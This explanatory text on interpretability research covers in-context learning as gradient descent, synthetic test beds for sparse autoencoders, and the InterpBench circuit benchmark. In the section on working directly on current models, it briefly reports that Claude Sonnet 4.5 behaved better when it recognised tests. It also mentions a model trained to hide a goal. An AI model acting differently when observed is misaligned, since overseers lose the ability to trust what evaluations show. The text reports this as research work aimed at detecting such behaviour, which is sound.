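Induction heads don't seem to explain how larger language models learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Another proposal is that these models run a form of gradient descent on the examples. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, calculates how the loss would change with each weight, then moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. In the proposal, the transformer's own weights stay fixed during a prompt, and gradient descent updates a much simpler model that exists only in the transformer's activations.

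This would make the transformer a "mesa-optimizer", a trained network that itself runs an optimisation algorithm. Mesa-optimizers are a long-standing concern in AI safety. A critic called the theory "big if true" in the Alignment Forum post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, but found the two papers under review disappointing. The evidence is very good for small networks trained on regression problems, but much weaker for language models.

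### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

The main toy result comes from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022). Each problem consisted of a random linear function *W* and ten random inputs **x**, each a vector of ten numbers, with *y* = *W***x** computed for each input. The network received the ten (**x**, *y*) pairs and had to predict *y* for an eleventh input. Every training step used new functions, so memorising answers did not help.

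Each token contained a whole (**x**, *y*) pair. The team also removed the softmax, which normally turns a head's attention scores into positive proportions that add up to 1. Without it, a head multiplies each value by its raw score and adds up the results. This is called linear attention.

Now suppose we solved the same problem by gradient descent. The squared error over *N* examples, and the change in *W* from one step with learning rate *η*, are

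$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|W\mathbf{x}_i - y_i\|^2, \qquad \Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W\mathbf{x}_i - y_i)\,\mathbf{x}_i^\top$$

If *W* starts at zero, the prediction for a new input after one step is

$$\Delta W\,\mathbf{x}_{\text{test}} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(\mathbf{x}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}_{\text{test}})$$

A linear attention head computes exactly this if its query is **x**<sub>test</sub>, its keys are the example inputs, its values are the example answers, and its output matrix multiplies the total by *η*/*N*.

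Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), which lie on the line *y* = 2*x*, and ask for the answer at *x* = 3 with a learning rate of 0.2:

- **Gradient descent:** The slope starts at 0, so the errors are −2 and −4. The gradient is (−2 × 1 − 4 × 2)/2 = −5, which moves the slope to 1. The prediction is 3.
- **Attention:** The scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. The weighted sum of the answers is 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and multiplying by 0.2/2 gives 3.

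The right answer is 6, so one step isn't enough. The first layer also updates the example tokens, subtracting from each *y* the part that a slope of 1 already explains, which leaves (1, 1) and (2, 2). A second layer can therefore take another step without any change to the weights. Repeating the calculation on these updated examples adds 0.5 to the slope and raises the prediction to 4.5.

With a learning rate of 0.4, one step would have found the right slope. But the learning rate is built into the layer's weights, so it is the same for every prompt. Given (0.5, 1) and (1, 2), which lie on the same line, a layer with a rate of 0.4 would reach a slope of only 0.5. Training can at best find a rate that works well on average.

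### What trained toy networks do

The derivation proves only that suitable weights exist, but in experiments with one layer of linear attention, training found them. Von Oswald and colleagues compared a trained layer with the constructed one on 10,000 new problems, and the two layers' predictions agreed almost perfectly. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights also looked the same as the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer with the same loss. When the inputs were larger than in training, both layers got worse in the same way. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, gave a theoretical reason to expect this result.

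Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Their behaviour matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step, to correct for the loss being steeper in some directions than others. For a five-layer network, the variant's settings had to be tuned separately for each layer, and simple rescaling no longer made the weights match. The evidence that deeper networks use this variant therefore comes mostly from their behaviour.

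The match was also less exact in more realistic networks. With softmax attention, one head couldn't equal a gradient descent step. Two heads came much closer, because one can cancel the distortion from the softmax in the other. When each *x* and *y* had separate tokens, a two-layer network seemed to use its first layer to copy each *y* to the token before it, and then performed as well as one gradient descent step. This resembles the copying step that precedes an induction head, but in the opposite direction. A GPT-style model can't attend to later tokens, so it would have to copy each *x* forward instead.

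### Faster methods than gradient descent

Later work questioned whether plain gradient descent accurately describes even the regression case. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, studied the weights that minimise the training loss. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), an overview of this literature, they showed that a network with these weights takes a *preconditioned* step, which means it rescales the directions of the input first, and that each additional layer can take another such step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, explains that a network can learn this rescaling from the usual spread of its training inputs and then converge much faster on typical prompts.

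Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued for a bigger departure, called iterative Newton's method. In one dimension, the ideal learning rate is 1/*s*, where *s* is the average of *x*². Newton's method improves an estimate *m* of this rate by repeating

$$m \leftarrow m(2 - sm)$$

In the example above, *s* is 2.5 and the ideal rate is 0.4. If both methods start with a rate of 0.2, their estimates of the slope, which should be 2, are:

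| Step | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1.992 |

Each step of gradient descent halves the error, measured as a fraction of the true slope, whereas each step of Newton's method squares it. Fu and colleagues found that in trained transformers, each middle layer improved the predictions by about as much as three iterations of Newton's method. Gradient descent would need exponentially more steps. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) showed that the transformer architecture can also express approximations of such methods for logistic regression, where the answers are categories.

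These findings improve the account of the toy networks but don't provide evidence about language models. They also make the proposal harder to test in language models, because a mismatch with plain gradient descent might only mean that the model uses a better method.

### From what transformers can do to what language models do

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, separated two claims that earlier papers tended to conflate. The first is that, for a given task, *some* transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent, which the derivation above proves for linear regression. The second is that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent on any task in models with weights from ordinary pretraining. The derivation can't establish this second claim because it is an empirical claim about real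 models.

The trained toy networks don't establish it either. Researchers trained them only on prompts made of examples followed by a query, all from one family of tasks, and then tested them on the same family. Language models are trained on ordinary text, and their ability to learn from examples emerges without direct training for it.

Shen and colleagues also argued that the weights of real models don't match the 2022 construction. At the scale of LLaMA-7B, the construction would need key and query matrices in which over 99.99% of the entries are zero, but the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This objection is weak because a model that represented **x** and *y* along rotated directions could do the same calculation with matrices that have hardly any zeros.

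### Tests in pretrained models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) had made the stronger claim, in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, that in-context learning in GPT models is implicit fine-tuning. They reported that in-context learning and fine-tuning behave similarly on real language tasks.

In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in the same 1.3-billion-parameter model and added a model with random weights as a baseline. One measure compares how the examples change each attention layer's output with how fine-tuning on them changes it. A score of 1 means that both changes point in the same direction. Across five datasets, the trained model scored between 0.04 and 0.17, and the baseline scored between 0.04 and 0.18. The baseline can't learn in context, so these scores are no evidence that the trained model learns by gradient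 descent. They also showed that the original version of this measure, which normalised the vectors first, can give two unrelated random changes a score of 0.25.

The untrained baseline was less damaging on a second measure, which compares attention patterns. The trained model scored 0.31 on one sentiment dataset and the untrained model scored 0.05, but the untrained model scored slightly higher on two of the five datasets.

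The order of computation in a transformer also gives reason to doubt that a prompt fine-tunes the model's own weights. In fine-tuning, the update to a layer depends on gradients that pass back through all the later layers. When a model processes a prompt, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. A version of gradient descent that respects this limit raised the average score on the first measure from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. The objection doesn't apply to the 2022 toy networks, because the model they update is a small implicit one.

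Shen and colleagues compared behaviour instead. Standard gradient descent averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference. The team gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of news classification in ten different orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. They varied much more than after fine-tuning on the same examples, even when the optimiser was somewhat sensitive to order. GPT-J and Qwen-7B showed the same pattern.

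This rules out an exact equivalence with standard gradient descent. Preconditioned gradient descent and Newton's method have the same problem, since in their usual forms they also ignore order. The test is less informative about an approximate equivalence, because fine-tuning went through the eight examples up to 200 times and became less sensitive to order as it continued, whereas a prompt usually presents each example once.

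The team also compared the ten most likely next tokens on four classification datasets, using one to eight examples. Prompting LLaMA-7B with the examples and fine-tuning it on them produced fewer tokens in common than prompting it with the examples in two different orders. However, fine-tuned versions of the model that differed only in learning rate and training time also tended to have few in common, so a low overlap doesn't by itself show that in-context learning differs from gradient descent.

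The difference in accuracy is harder to dismiss. In-context learning mostly did better than fine-tuning and improved faster with more examples. Fine-tuning needed far more data to reach comparable accuracy:

| Dataset | Fine-tuned on 8 examples | Fine-tuned on 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 42% | 69% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 49% | 75% |
| CB (inference) | 39% | 72% |
| RTE (inference) | 36% | 65% |

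Most of these tests compare prompting with fine-tuning the whole model, but the toy account doesn't predict that the two will match. Shen and colleagues tried to get closer to the toy account by fine-tuning only the value matrix of a single layer, and saw similar gaps. But they chose the layers from hints in the toy papers, because searching for the real implicit model was infeasible. They concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

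### Weaker kinds of equivalence

More recent theoretical work has proved a much more general equivalence, which says correspondingly less. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that the effect of a prompt's examples is always the same as that of some change to the weights of the next MLP layer. Let **a** be the attention layer's output for a token without the examples, **δ** the change that the examples make to it, and *W* the MLP's first matrix. Then the change is

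$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\boldsymbol{\delta})\,\mathbf{a}^\top}{\|\mathbf{a}\|^2}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad (W + \Delta W)\,\mathbf{a} = W(\mathbf{a} + \boldsymbol{\delta})$$

*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proved a similar result for a design modelled on Google's Gemma.

The equation holds for any prompt and any weights, including random ones, so it can't be used to determine whether a model has learned anything. The update also differs for each token being processed, and computing it requires knowing the examples' effect. Dherin and colleagues describe the updates as a kind of gradient descent, but acknowledge that any series of additive updates can be described this way with a suitable choice of loss. With linear attention and the right weights, that loss becomes the ordinary squared error, which recovers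 the 2022 result. They found that the implicit updates aligned closely with those from real fine-tuning, but again in transformers trained on linear regression.

*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) extends the analogy to prompts that contain a model's earlier attempts and their scores. It proves that attention can imitate a reinforcement learning method that gives more weight to attempts with higher scores, though the match is exact only under simplifying conditions.

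The newest direct comparison in language models counts against the stronger claim. In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on a set of examples, and compared this with putting the same examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning and prompting produced quite different attention outputs, especially in the middle layers. With four examples of sentiment classification, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got 85% right from the prompt and 65% after fine-tuning. On a multiple-choice science task, the two methods were about equally accurate.

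Mishra and colleagues then trained the weights to reproduce the attention outputs the prompt had caused, before fine-tuning as usual. Accuracy on the sentiment task rose to 90%. A fixed change to the weights can therefore reproduce much of a prompt's effect, which is consistent with the weaker equivalence. However, ordinary fine-tuning on a few labelled examples doesn't produce that change.

The toy account makes a more specific prediction that none of these studies tested in a language model. If each layer takes a step of gradient descent, the model should store something like the remaining error on each example, and that error should shrink with each layer. Researchers could look for this quantity in the residual stream, alter it, and check whether the answer changes by the amount gradient descent predicts.

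## The argument for a test bed in between, and the arguments against it

Researchers can look for induction heads in a real language model, but they can't check a sparse autoencoder (SAE) there, because nobody has a list of the model's features. Intermediate test beds are meant to get round this problem, and the argument for them has four steps:

1. Before trusting a method, researchers need to compare its answers with correct ones.
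2. Nobody knows the correct answers for real language models.
3. Toy models come with correct answers, but they lack some properties of real models, and any of those properties might break the method.
4. Researchers should therefore build something that has both the properties and the correct answers.

Sorting virtual weights by size shows that the risk in step 3 is real. The method finds the useful connections in the five-feature pentagon but is unreliable in Turner and colleagues' one-layer language model. Testing it only on the pentagon would not have revealed this problem.

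Step 4 is the most doubtful because it assumes that researchers know which properties break methods and can add those properties without losing track of the correct answers. The test beds discussed later attempt this in different ways. InterpBench trains known circuits into transformers, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate activations from known features, the Sparse Transformer has units that can serve as a reference, and TinySQL sets one task at increasing levels of difficulty.

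### The case for small language models

Neel Nanda, who worked on the two-layer transformers of 2021 and was first author of the modular addition study, has argued for studying one- and two-layer transformers trained the same way as larger ones. These models have readable inputs and outputs, with little room for complicated computation in between. Nanda grants the objection that nobody's real goal is to understand a two-layer model.

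He gives two reasons to study such models anyway. They may contain circuits that recur in larger models, as induction heads do. Researchers may also learn from them how to reverse engineer networks in general. For example, the two-layer models helped him see the residual stream as the central object in a transformer. He is less sure of this second benefit, because some techniques that work well in toy models have generalised less well.

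Nanda guesses that the lessons carry over often enough to justify a good deal of work, as long as researchers carefully test how far they do. His main example shows why this testing is needed. He said induction heads seemed to be a core mechanism behind few-shot learning, which was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time, but Yin and Steinhardt's ablations later pointed to function vector heads instead.

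### What a pass or a failure is worth

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's lower-bound argument implies that we learn more about an SAE design when it fails their benchmark, where features are directions by construction, than when it passes.

Failing in the test bed can be stronger evidence about a method than passing. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20 of 100 methods work on real models, and that 19 of those 20 pass the test, but so do 40 of the other 80. Of the 59 methods that pass, 19 work, or 32%. Of the 41 that fail, only one works, or 2.4%. A pass therefore raises the chance that a method works only modestly, from 20% to 32%, while a failure nearly rules the method out.

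The result depends on both pass rates:

| Working methods that pass | Other methods that pass | Chance that a method works if it passes | Chance that it works if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 32% | 2.4% |
| 60% | 50% | 23% | 17% |
| 95% | 10% | 70% | 1.4% |

In the second row, the test bed is difficult in ways that real models are not. Many good methods fail on it, so a failure means little. In the third row, most bad methods fail, so a pass is good evidence that a method works. Researchers hope to get this result by making test beds more realistic.

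### Is the artificial setting really easier?

The lower-bound argument requires that nearly every method that works on real models also works in the test bed. SynthSAEBench provides some evidence that its task is at least possible. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained linear classifiers, called probes, to detect individual features from the synthetic activations. The probes' average F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.974. The best SAE design reached about 0.88, so it missed information that a linear method could detect. But the probes were trained on labelled examples and SAEs are not, so we don't know whether any method could do as well without labels.

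Other aspects of the benchmark might make it *harder* than a language model. The recommended SAEs have 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, which makes them more likely to mix several features in one latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than the model has features, so SAE designers need to solve this problem anyway. This is reasonable, but nobody knows how large the shortage of latents is in a real model.

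Nobody knows how crowded the features are in a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the benchmark's feature directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. If Gemma represents far fewer features, the benchmark is harder than Gemma in this respect. The benchmark's directions also started out random, whereas Prieto and colleagues found that related words share directions in an autoencoder trained on text statistics. A method that relies on such structure could fail the benchmark and still work on a language model.

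Changing the settings can also change which design looks best. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature vary more, the standard SAE design recovered the directions better than any other, although it isn't the best under the default settings.

So a failure is weaker evidence against SAEs than the 2.4% suggests, unless it persists when researchers vary settings like these. Still, SAEs fall short even when the features are directions. Their defenders sometimes attribute poor results in language models to the features there not really being directions, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

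### Properties that nobody thought to include

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that real networks may have "unknown unknowns", properties that nobody has thought to model. They also don't know what values would be realistic for known properties, such as correlation between features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's best reply is that several known problems with SAEs in language models also appear in their synthetic data. If a test bed reproduces a problem, it probably contains something like the cause. This evidence is partly circular, though, because they included correlated and nested features knowing that these cause trouble for SAEs. The evidence would be more convincing if researchers first saw a problem in the test bed and then confirmed it in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suggest building synthetic models on different theories of how networks represent concepts, and checking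 which ones make SAEs behave as they do in language models.

Another option is to train the test bed on natural text, as with the Sparse Transformer. The test bed can then acquire properties that nobody has thought of. However, the builder no longer chooses the features, so the ground truth is less certain.

### Models that match until the data change

A test bed might also resemble a real model on ordinary inputs but not on unusual ones. Researchers often simplify a trained network in order to interpret it, for example by keeping only the few directions in which its activations vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found that a simplified network can behave like the original on ordinary inputs but differ from it on unfamiliar ones.

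The main task was to predict closing brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. After "([]{", for example, the only closing bracket that can come next is "}", so the network must find the most recent unclosed bracket. The network was a transformer with two layers of one head each, trained on 200,000 sequences. Its first layer seemed to compute the nesting depth at each position, and its second layer used this depth to find the unclosed bracket.

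They then simplified the second head by projecting its keys and queries onto a few directions, chosen using 1,000 training sequences. With only four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often disagreed with it, so anyone who relied on the simplified network would have underestimated the original.

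Friedman and colleagues found the opposite effect with a different simplification, in which they made the head attend only to its highest-scoring position. This changed little except on sequences nested more deeply than those in training, where the original network got about 75% right and the simplified one did slightly better. Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network also improved when they removed all but five frequencies from its logits. In both cases, the simplified network was better at the task than the original, so it is a misleading guide to the original's mistakes.

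Friedman and colleagues also trained larger models to predict the next character in Java functions. Simplified versions of these models were again less faithful on unfamiliar code, such as more deeply nested Java or functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap varied with the kind of prediction. The researchers suggest it is widest when a model must use one particular feature precisely, as in bracket matching, and narrower when many local clues contribute.

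This is only indirect evidence about test beds, because a test bed is a separate model, not a simplified copy of a real one. But both are stand-ins for a real model, so the same concern applies. Friedman and colleagues could detect the problem because they controlled the training data and so knew which inputs were new. The builder of a test bed can also control the training data, and can guard against the problem by requiring a method's explanations to predict behaviour on new inputs. This is much harder with a language model trained on a large part of the internet.

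### Dependence on architecture

A method might also do well on one kind of transformer and badly on another. In standard attention, each head computes its own queries, keys and values. Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use the grouped kind. For each task, Venkatesh counted how many heads had to be ablated, starting with the most important, to do 80% damage:

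| Task | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Repeated random tokens | no circuit found, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Recall of facts known to all three models in the family | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

By this measure, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model is easier to analyse than the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. Venkatesh concludes that architecture is a better predictor than size of how concentrated a circuit is. If so, researchers can't assume that a smaller model is simpler, and a test bed with standard attention may be a poor guide to models with grouped attention.

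The difference is large, but there are reasons to doubt this explanation. The two families also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The counts may not be comparable either. Venkatesh ablated heads by zeroing their values, and in these Qwen models each set of values serves six or seven query heads, so one ablation can disable a whole group.

The location of the most important heads is also suspicious. In the two larger Qwen models, the top head is in the first layer both for identifying the indirect object and for recalling facts. The rest of the model may depend on that layer for everything, in which case ablating it would ruin performance on both tasks without revealing a compact circuit for either. Venkatesh's control ablations were in other layers, so they don't rule this out.

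Venkatesh says that isolating the effect of grouped attention would require training matched models with and without it. This is much more practical with small models. Such a comparison can reveal a lot. In Zhong and colleagues' modular addition networks, holding the attention constant was enough to replace the Clock algorithm with the Pizza algorithm. Dependence on architecture is therefore a better reason to build test beds in several architectures than to abandon them.

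### Working directly on current models

By December 2025, Nanda had become less favourable to small models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post he wrote with colleagues at Google DeepMind, explains why the company's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. The team now prefers problems that bear directly on the safety of future AI systems. It doesn't count toy models, GPT-2 small or "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately train to have some property) among the most useful settings for open-ended research. It worries that these settings are so artificial that researchers may study quirks that don't generalise. It accepts that great projects can be done in them, but holds such projects to a higher standard.

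The team recommends using objective "proxy tasks" to measure progress towards the real goal. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

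This challenges the first step of the argument for test beds. The researchers didn't need a list of Sonnet's true features to make progress, because they could see whether its behaviour changed. Google DeepMind's experience with SAEs also supports this objection. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and in hindsight thinks it relied too much on how accurately they reconstructed activations, because nobody knew how useful a given improvement was. It learned more from testing SAEs on tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built on SAE latents to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

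But proxy tasks can mislead too. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that does well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions of lying. In the Sonnet case, the team notes that the subtracted direction might have contained something related to misalignment and so caused the bad behaviour. The team doubts this, but a change in behaviour alone can't rule it out. A model with a known internal structure would help show whether the method isolates the intended concept.

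Google DeepMind also praises a study in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked others to find it. The model is a kind of intermediate test bed, because the researchers knew the goal in advance. So the team accepts test beds with a known ground truth, but it wants them to be close to current models and to a specific safety problem, and most toy models are close to neither.

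Others objected that the pragmatic approach would hold back basic research. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that important scientific contributions often come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted their uses. The team agrees that some of the field should work this way, but its members disagree about how much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that if researchers judge interpretability by its performance on tasks, only work that beats simpler methods will survive, whether or not it produces understanding. These arguments support basic research in general, but they don't show that small artificial models are a good way to do it.

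### Four criteria for a test bed

The most basic requirement is known ground truth. The builder should be able to say how they know what the model contains and how complete that knowledge is. Ground truth lets researchers check the field's metrics as well as its methods. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true features of a synthetic model and scored it on spurious correlation removal, which measures how well ablating latents removes a bias from a classifier. The perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Researchers couldn't run this check on a language model because they couldn't build a perfect SAE for it.

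Realism should be measured, and the choice of measure matters. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared the activations of 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. Their similarity measure is 1 when two models arrange the problems in the same way, apart from rotation and scale. It averaged 0.875 in the earlier layers but only 0.274 after the point where a probe could start to predict whether a model's answer would be correct. Models with random weights were also more similar to one another than trained models were (0.864 versus 0.612). A test bed could therefore score well on such a measure even if its computation were nothing like a real model's. A better test of realism would compare properties that are likely to affect the method being tested, such as how often features occur together.

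A test bed must also be able to tell methods apart, so the differences between their scores must be larger than the noise, and good methods mustn't all get top marks. In one of Chanin's synthetic tests, a classifier that had to detect a feature from at most 16 latents was over 99% accurate with almost every trained SAE, even though the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. On Gemma-2-2b, one metric was too noisy. The average score was 0.094, but two SAEs had to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to distinguish them reliably.

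The last criterion is agreement with real models. Since rankings of similar SAEs in language models are unstable, researchers should begin with large differences that are visible in both settings. One example comes from the spurious correlation removal metric. When Chanin ablated 500 latents at a time, SAEs for Gemma-2-2b scored worse the longer they trained, which suggests that something is wrong with the metric. In the synthetic model, the same version of the metric had a rank correlation of −0.64 with how well the SAEs matched the true directions. But agreement should also hold under reasonable changes to the test bed. With the usual setting of 10 latents, the correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, depending on how Chanin configured the synthetic model.

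## InterpBench: transformers trained to contain a known circuit

*InterpBench* trains small transformers to carry out known programs, so the circuit in each one is known in advance. The aim is to test circuit discovery methods, which automatically search a network for the components and connections behind a behaviour. In real language models, researchers judge these methods by faithfulness or by comparing their output with circuits that people found by hand, such as the one for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, but neither approach can show that a method has found the right circuit.

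### Tracr and its mostly empty transformers

Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, compiles RASP programs into transformer weights, with no training. RASP is a small programming language whose operations match what attention and MLP layers can do. One RASP program computes, at each position in a sequence, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the sequence "c x a", it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. In the compiled transformer, an MLP marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks up to the current position.

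Gradient descent would be very unlikely to produce the transformers that Tracr generates. *InterpBench* points out that most of their weights and activations are zero, and that none of their features are in superposition. A circuit discovery method could therefore score well just by discarding whatever is zero. Lindner and colleagues tried compressing the residual stream to make the models more realistic, but components that were entirely zero stayed zero.

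### Training a network to follow a program

InterpBench keeps Tracr's circuits and trains new weights for them. The training builds on interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues published in 2022. An interchange intervention runs a network on one input, the base, but replaces a component's activation with its value on another input, the source. The same intervention on a program replaces the value of a variable.

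Suppose the base is "c x a" and the source is "x x a". Replacing the program's marks with those from the source changes its answers from 0, 1/2 and 1/3 to 1, 1 and 2/3. If a network's first MLP computes the marks, replacing that MLP's output with its value on the source should change the network's answers in the same way.

Before training, the researchers align each variable *V* in the program with a component *A* of the network. IIT then penalises any difference between the program *P* and the network *N* when both undergo the same replacement, for base *b* and source *s*:

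$$L_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(P_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\; N_{A \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

This loss never tests the unaligned components. *InterpBench* illustrates the problem with a network of three components that should compute 3*x* + 2 using only one of them. To see how this can go wrong, suppose that the output is the sum of

$$A = 3x, \qquad U_1 = x + 1, \qquad U_2 = 1 - x$$

At *x* = 1, the output is 3 + 2 + 0 = 5, which is correct. Replacing *A* with its value at *x* = 4 gives 12 + 2 + 0 = 14, the correct output for *x* = 4. The network passes every such test because the *x* in *U*<sub>1</sub> always cancels the −*x* in *U*<sub>2</sub>. But replacing *U*<sub>1</sub> alone gives 3 + 5 + 0 = 8 instead of 5. A discovery method that reported *U*<sub>1</sub> as part of the circuit would be scored as wrong against the answer key, even though *U*<sub>1</sub> does affect the network's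 output.

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), which the InterpBench team introduced, adds a loss for each unaligned component *U*. If *y*<sub>b</sub> is the correct answer for the base, then

$$L_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; N_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

Replacing an unaligned component must now leave the answer unchanged. In the example, *U*<sub>1</sub> and *U*<sub>2</sub> can no longer vary with *x*, though both could equal 1 for every input and still supply the 2. A third loss trains the network to give correct answers without interventions.

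### How well is the circuit known?

The benchmark contains 86 models. Of these, 26 implement programs written by GPT-4, 59 implement programs from a collection called TracrBench, and one has a simplified IOI circuit of three heads in a chain. The tasks include flagging spam keywords, reversing words and tripling numbers. The team gave the networks up to four heads per layer, where Tracr usually has one or two, so that some heads would lie outside the circuit. The published tests use only 16 of the program-based models, plus the IOI model for some checks.

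In these 16 models, replacing a component outside the circuit with its value on another input almost never changed the answer, and at most did so 9% of the time. Replacing a component inside the circuit changed the answer every time for many of the components. In models trained with IIT alone, several components outside the circuit affected the answers, so the problem in the 3*x* + 2 example also arises in practice.

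The result depends on the type of ablation. Replacing single components with their averages gave the same result, but setting them to zero did not. In one model, zeroing a component outside the circuit changed every answer. The answer key may still be right. For example, if *U*<sub>1</sub> is always 1, setting it to zero turns 5 into 4, although *U*<sub>1</sub> contains no information about *x*.

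The results were more worrying when the team replaced all the outside components with their averages at once, leaving the circuit to work alone. On the classification tasks, between 63% and 100% of its answers were correct. On the fraction-of-"x" task, none of its answers were within 0.05 of the right one, and 84% were within 0.25, which is a large error for a fraction. The team attributes this to making so many ablations at once, which produces activations unlike the network's normal ones, as also happens in natural models.

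Components outside the circuit could also back each other up. SIIT originally intervened on one of them at a time, so two components that served as backups for each other could each have passed the test as long as the other was working. For the 69 models added later, the team replaced a random half or so of the outside components together to discourage such backups. The known circuits are therefore probably more reliable for the newer models than for the 16 in the published comparison.

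### Do the models resemble natural ones?

The realism checks compare InterpBench models with natural models trained on the same small tasks. They don't compare them with language models.

For the fraction task, the team compared histograms of the weights in one MLP matrix. The KL divergence from the natural model's histogram was 6.87 for the Tracr model and 0.16 for the SIIT model. This is a weak test of similarity, since a histogram ignores where the weights are in the matrix. Shuffling them at random would ruin the network without changing the histogram.

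The other check is more informative because it uses a method that the benchmark is meant to test. The team ran the discovery method ACDC at many settings, replaced the components ACDC rejected with their averages, and recorded how accurate the model remained. Across these settings, the accuracy of SIIT models correlated with that of natural models at 0.80, compared with 0.57 for Tracr models and 0.86 for IIT models. SIIT's strictness may therefore make models slightly less realistic than IIT does, though the team considers the difference too small to support any conclusion.

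### Methods for finding circuits

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) works backwards from the output. It replaces the signal along one connection at a time with its value on another input, and removes the connection if the output changes by less than a threshold. This is slow because each connection requires its own run of the model.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all of these effects at once from gradients. If a signal is *a* on the base and *a*′ on the source, and *m* is the output being measured, then

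$$\text{effect} \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

with the gradient taken at *a*. The estimate is poor when the output doesn't respond in a straight line. Suppose *m* = ReLU(*a* − 1) and the signal goes from 0 to 4. The output rises from 0 to 3, but its slope at 0 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. The integrated-gradients variant, EAP-IG, averages the slope at several points along the way. At 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 the slopes are 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.75, and 4 × 0.75 gives the correct effect of 3.

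Subnetwork probing (SP) uses gradient descent to find a mask that switches off as many components as possible while preserving the model's output. An edge version masks connections instead.

How much each method removes depends on its settings, so the team scored the methods by AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen true connection ranks above a randomly chosen false one, which makes 0.5 chance level and 1 perfect. ACDC had the best results overall:

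| ACDC compared with | *p*-value | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Node SP | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Edge SP | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.56 |

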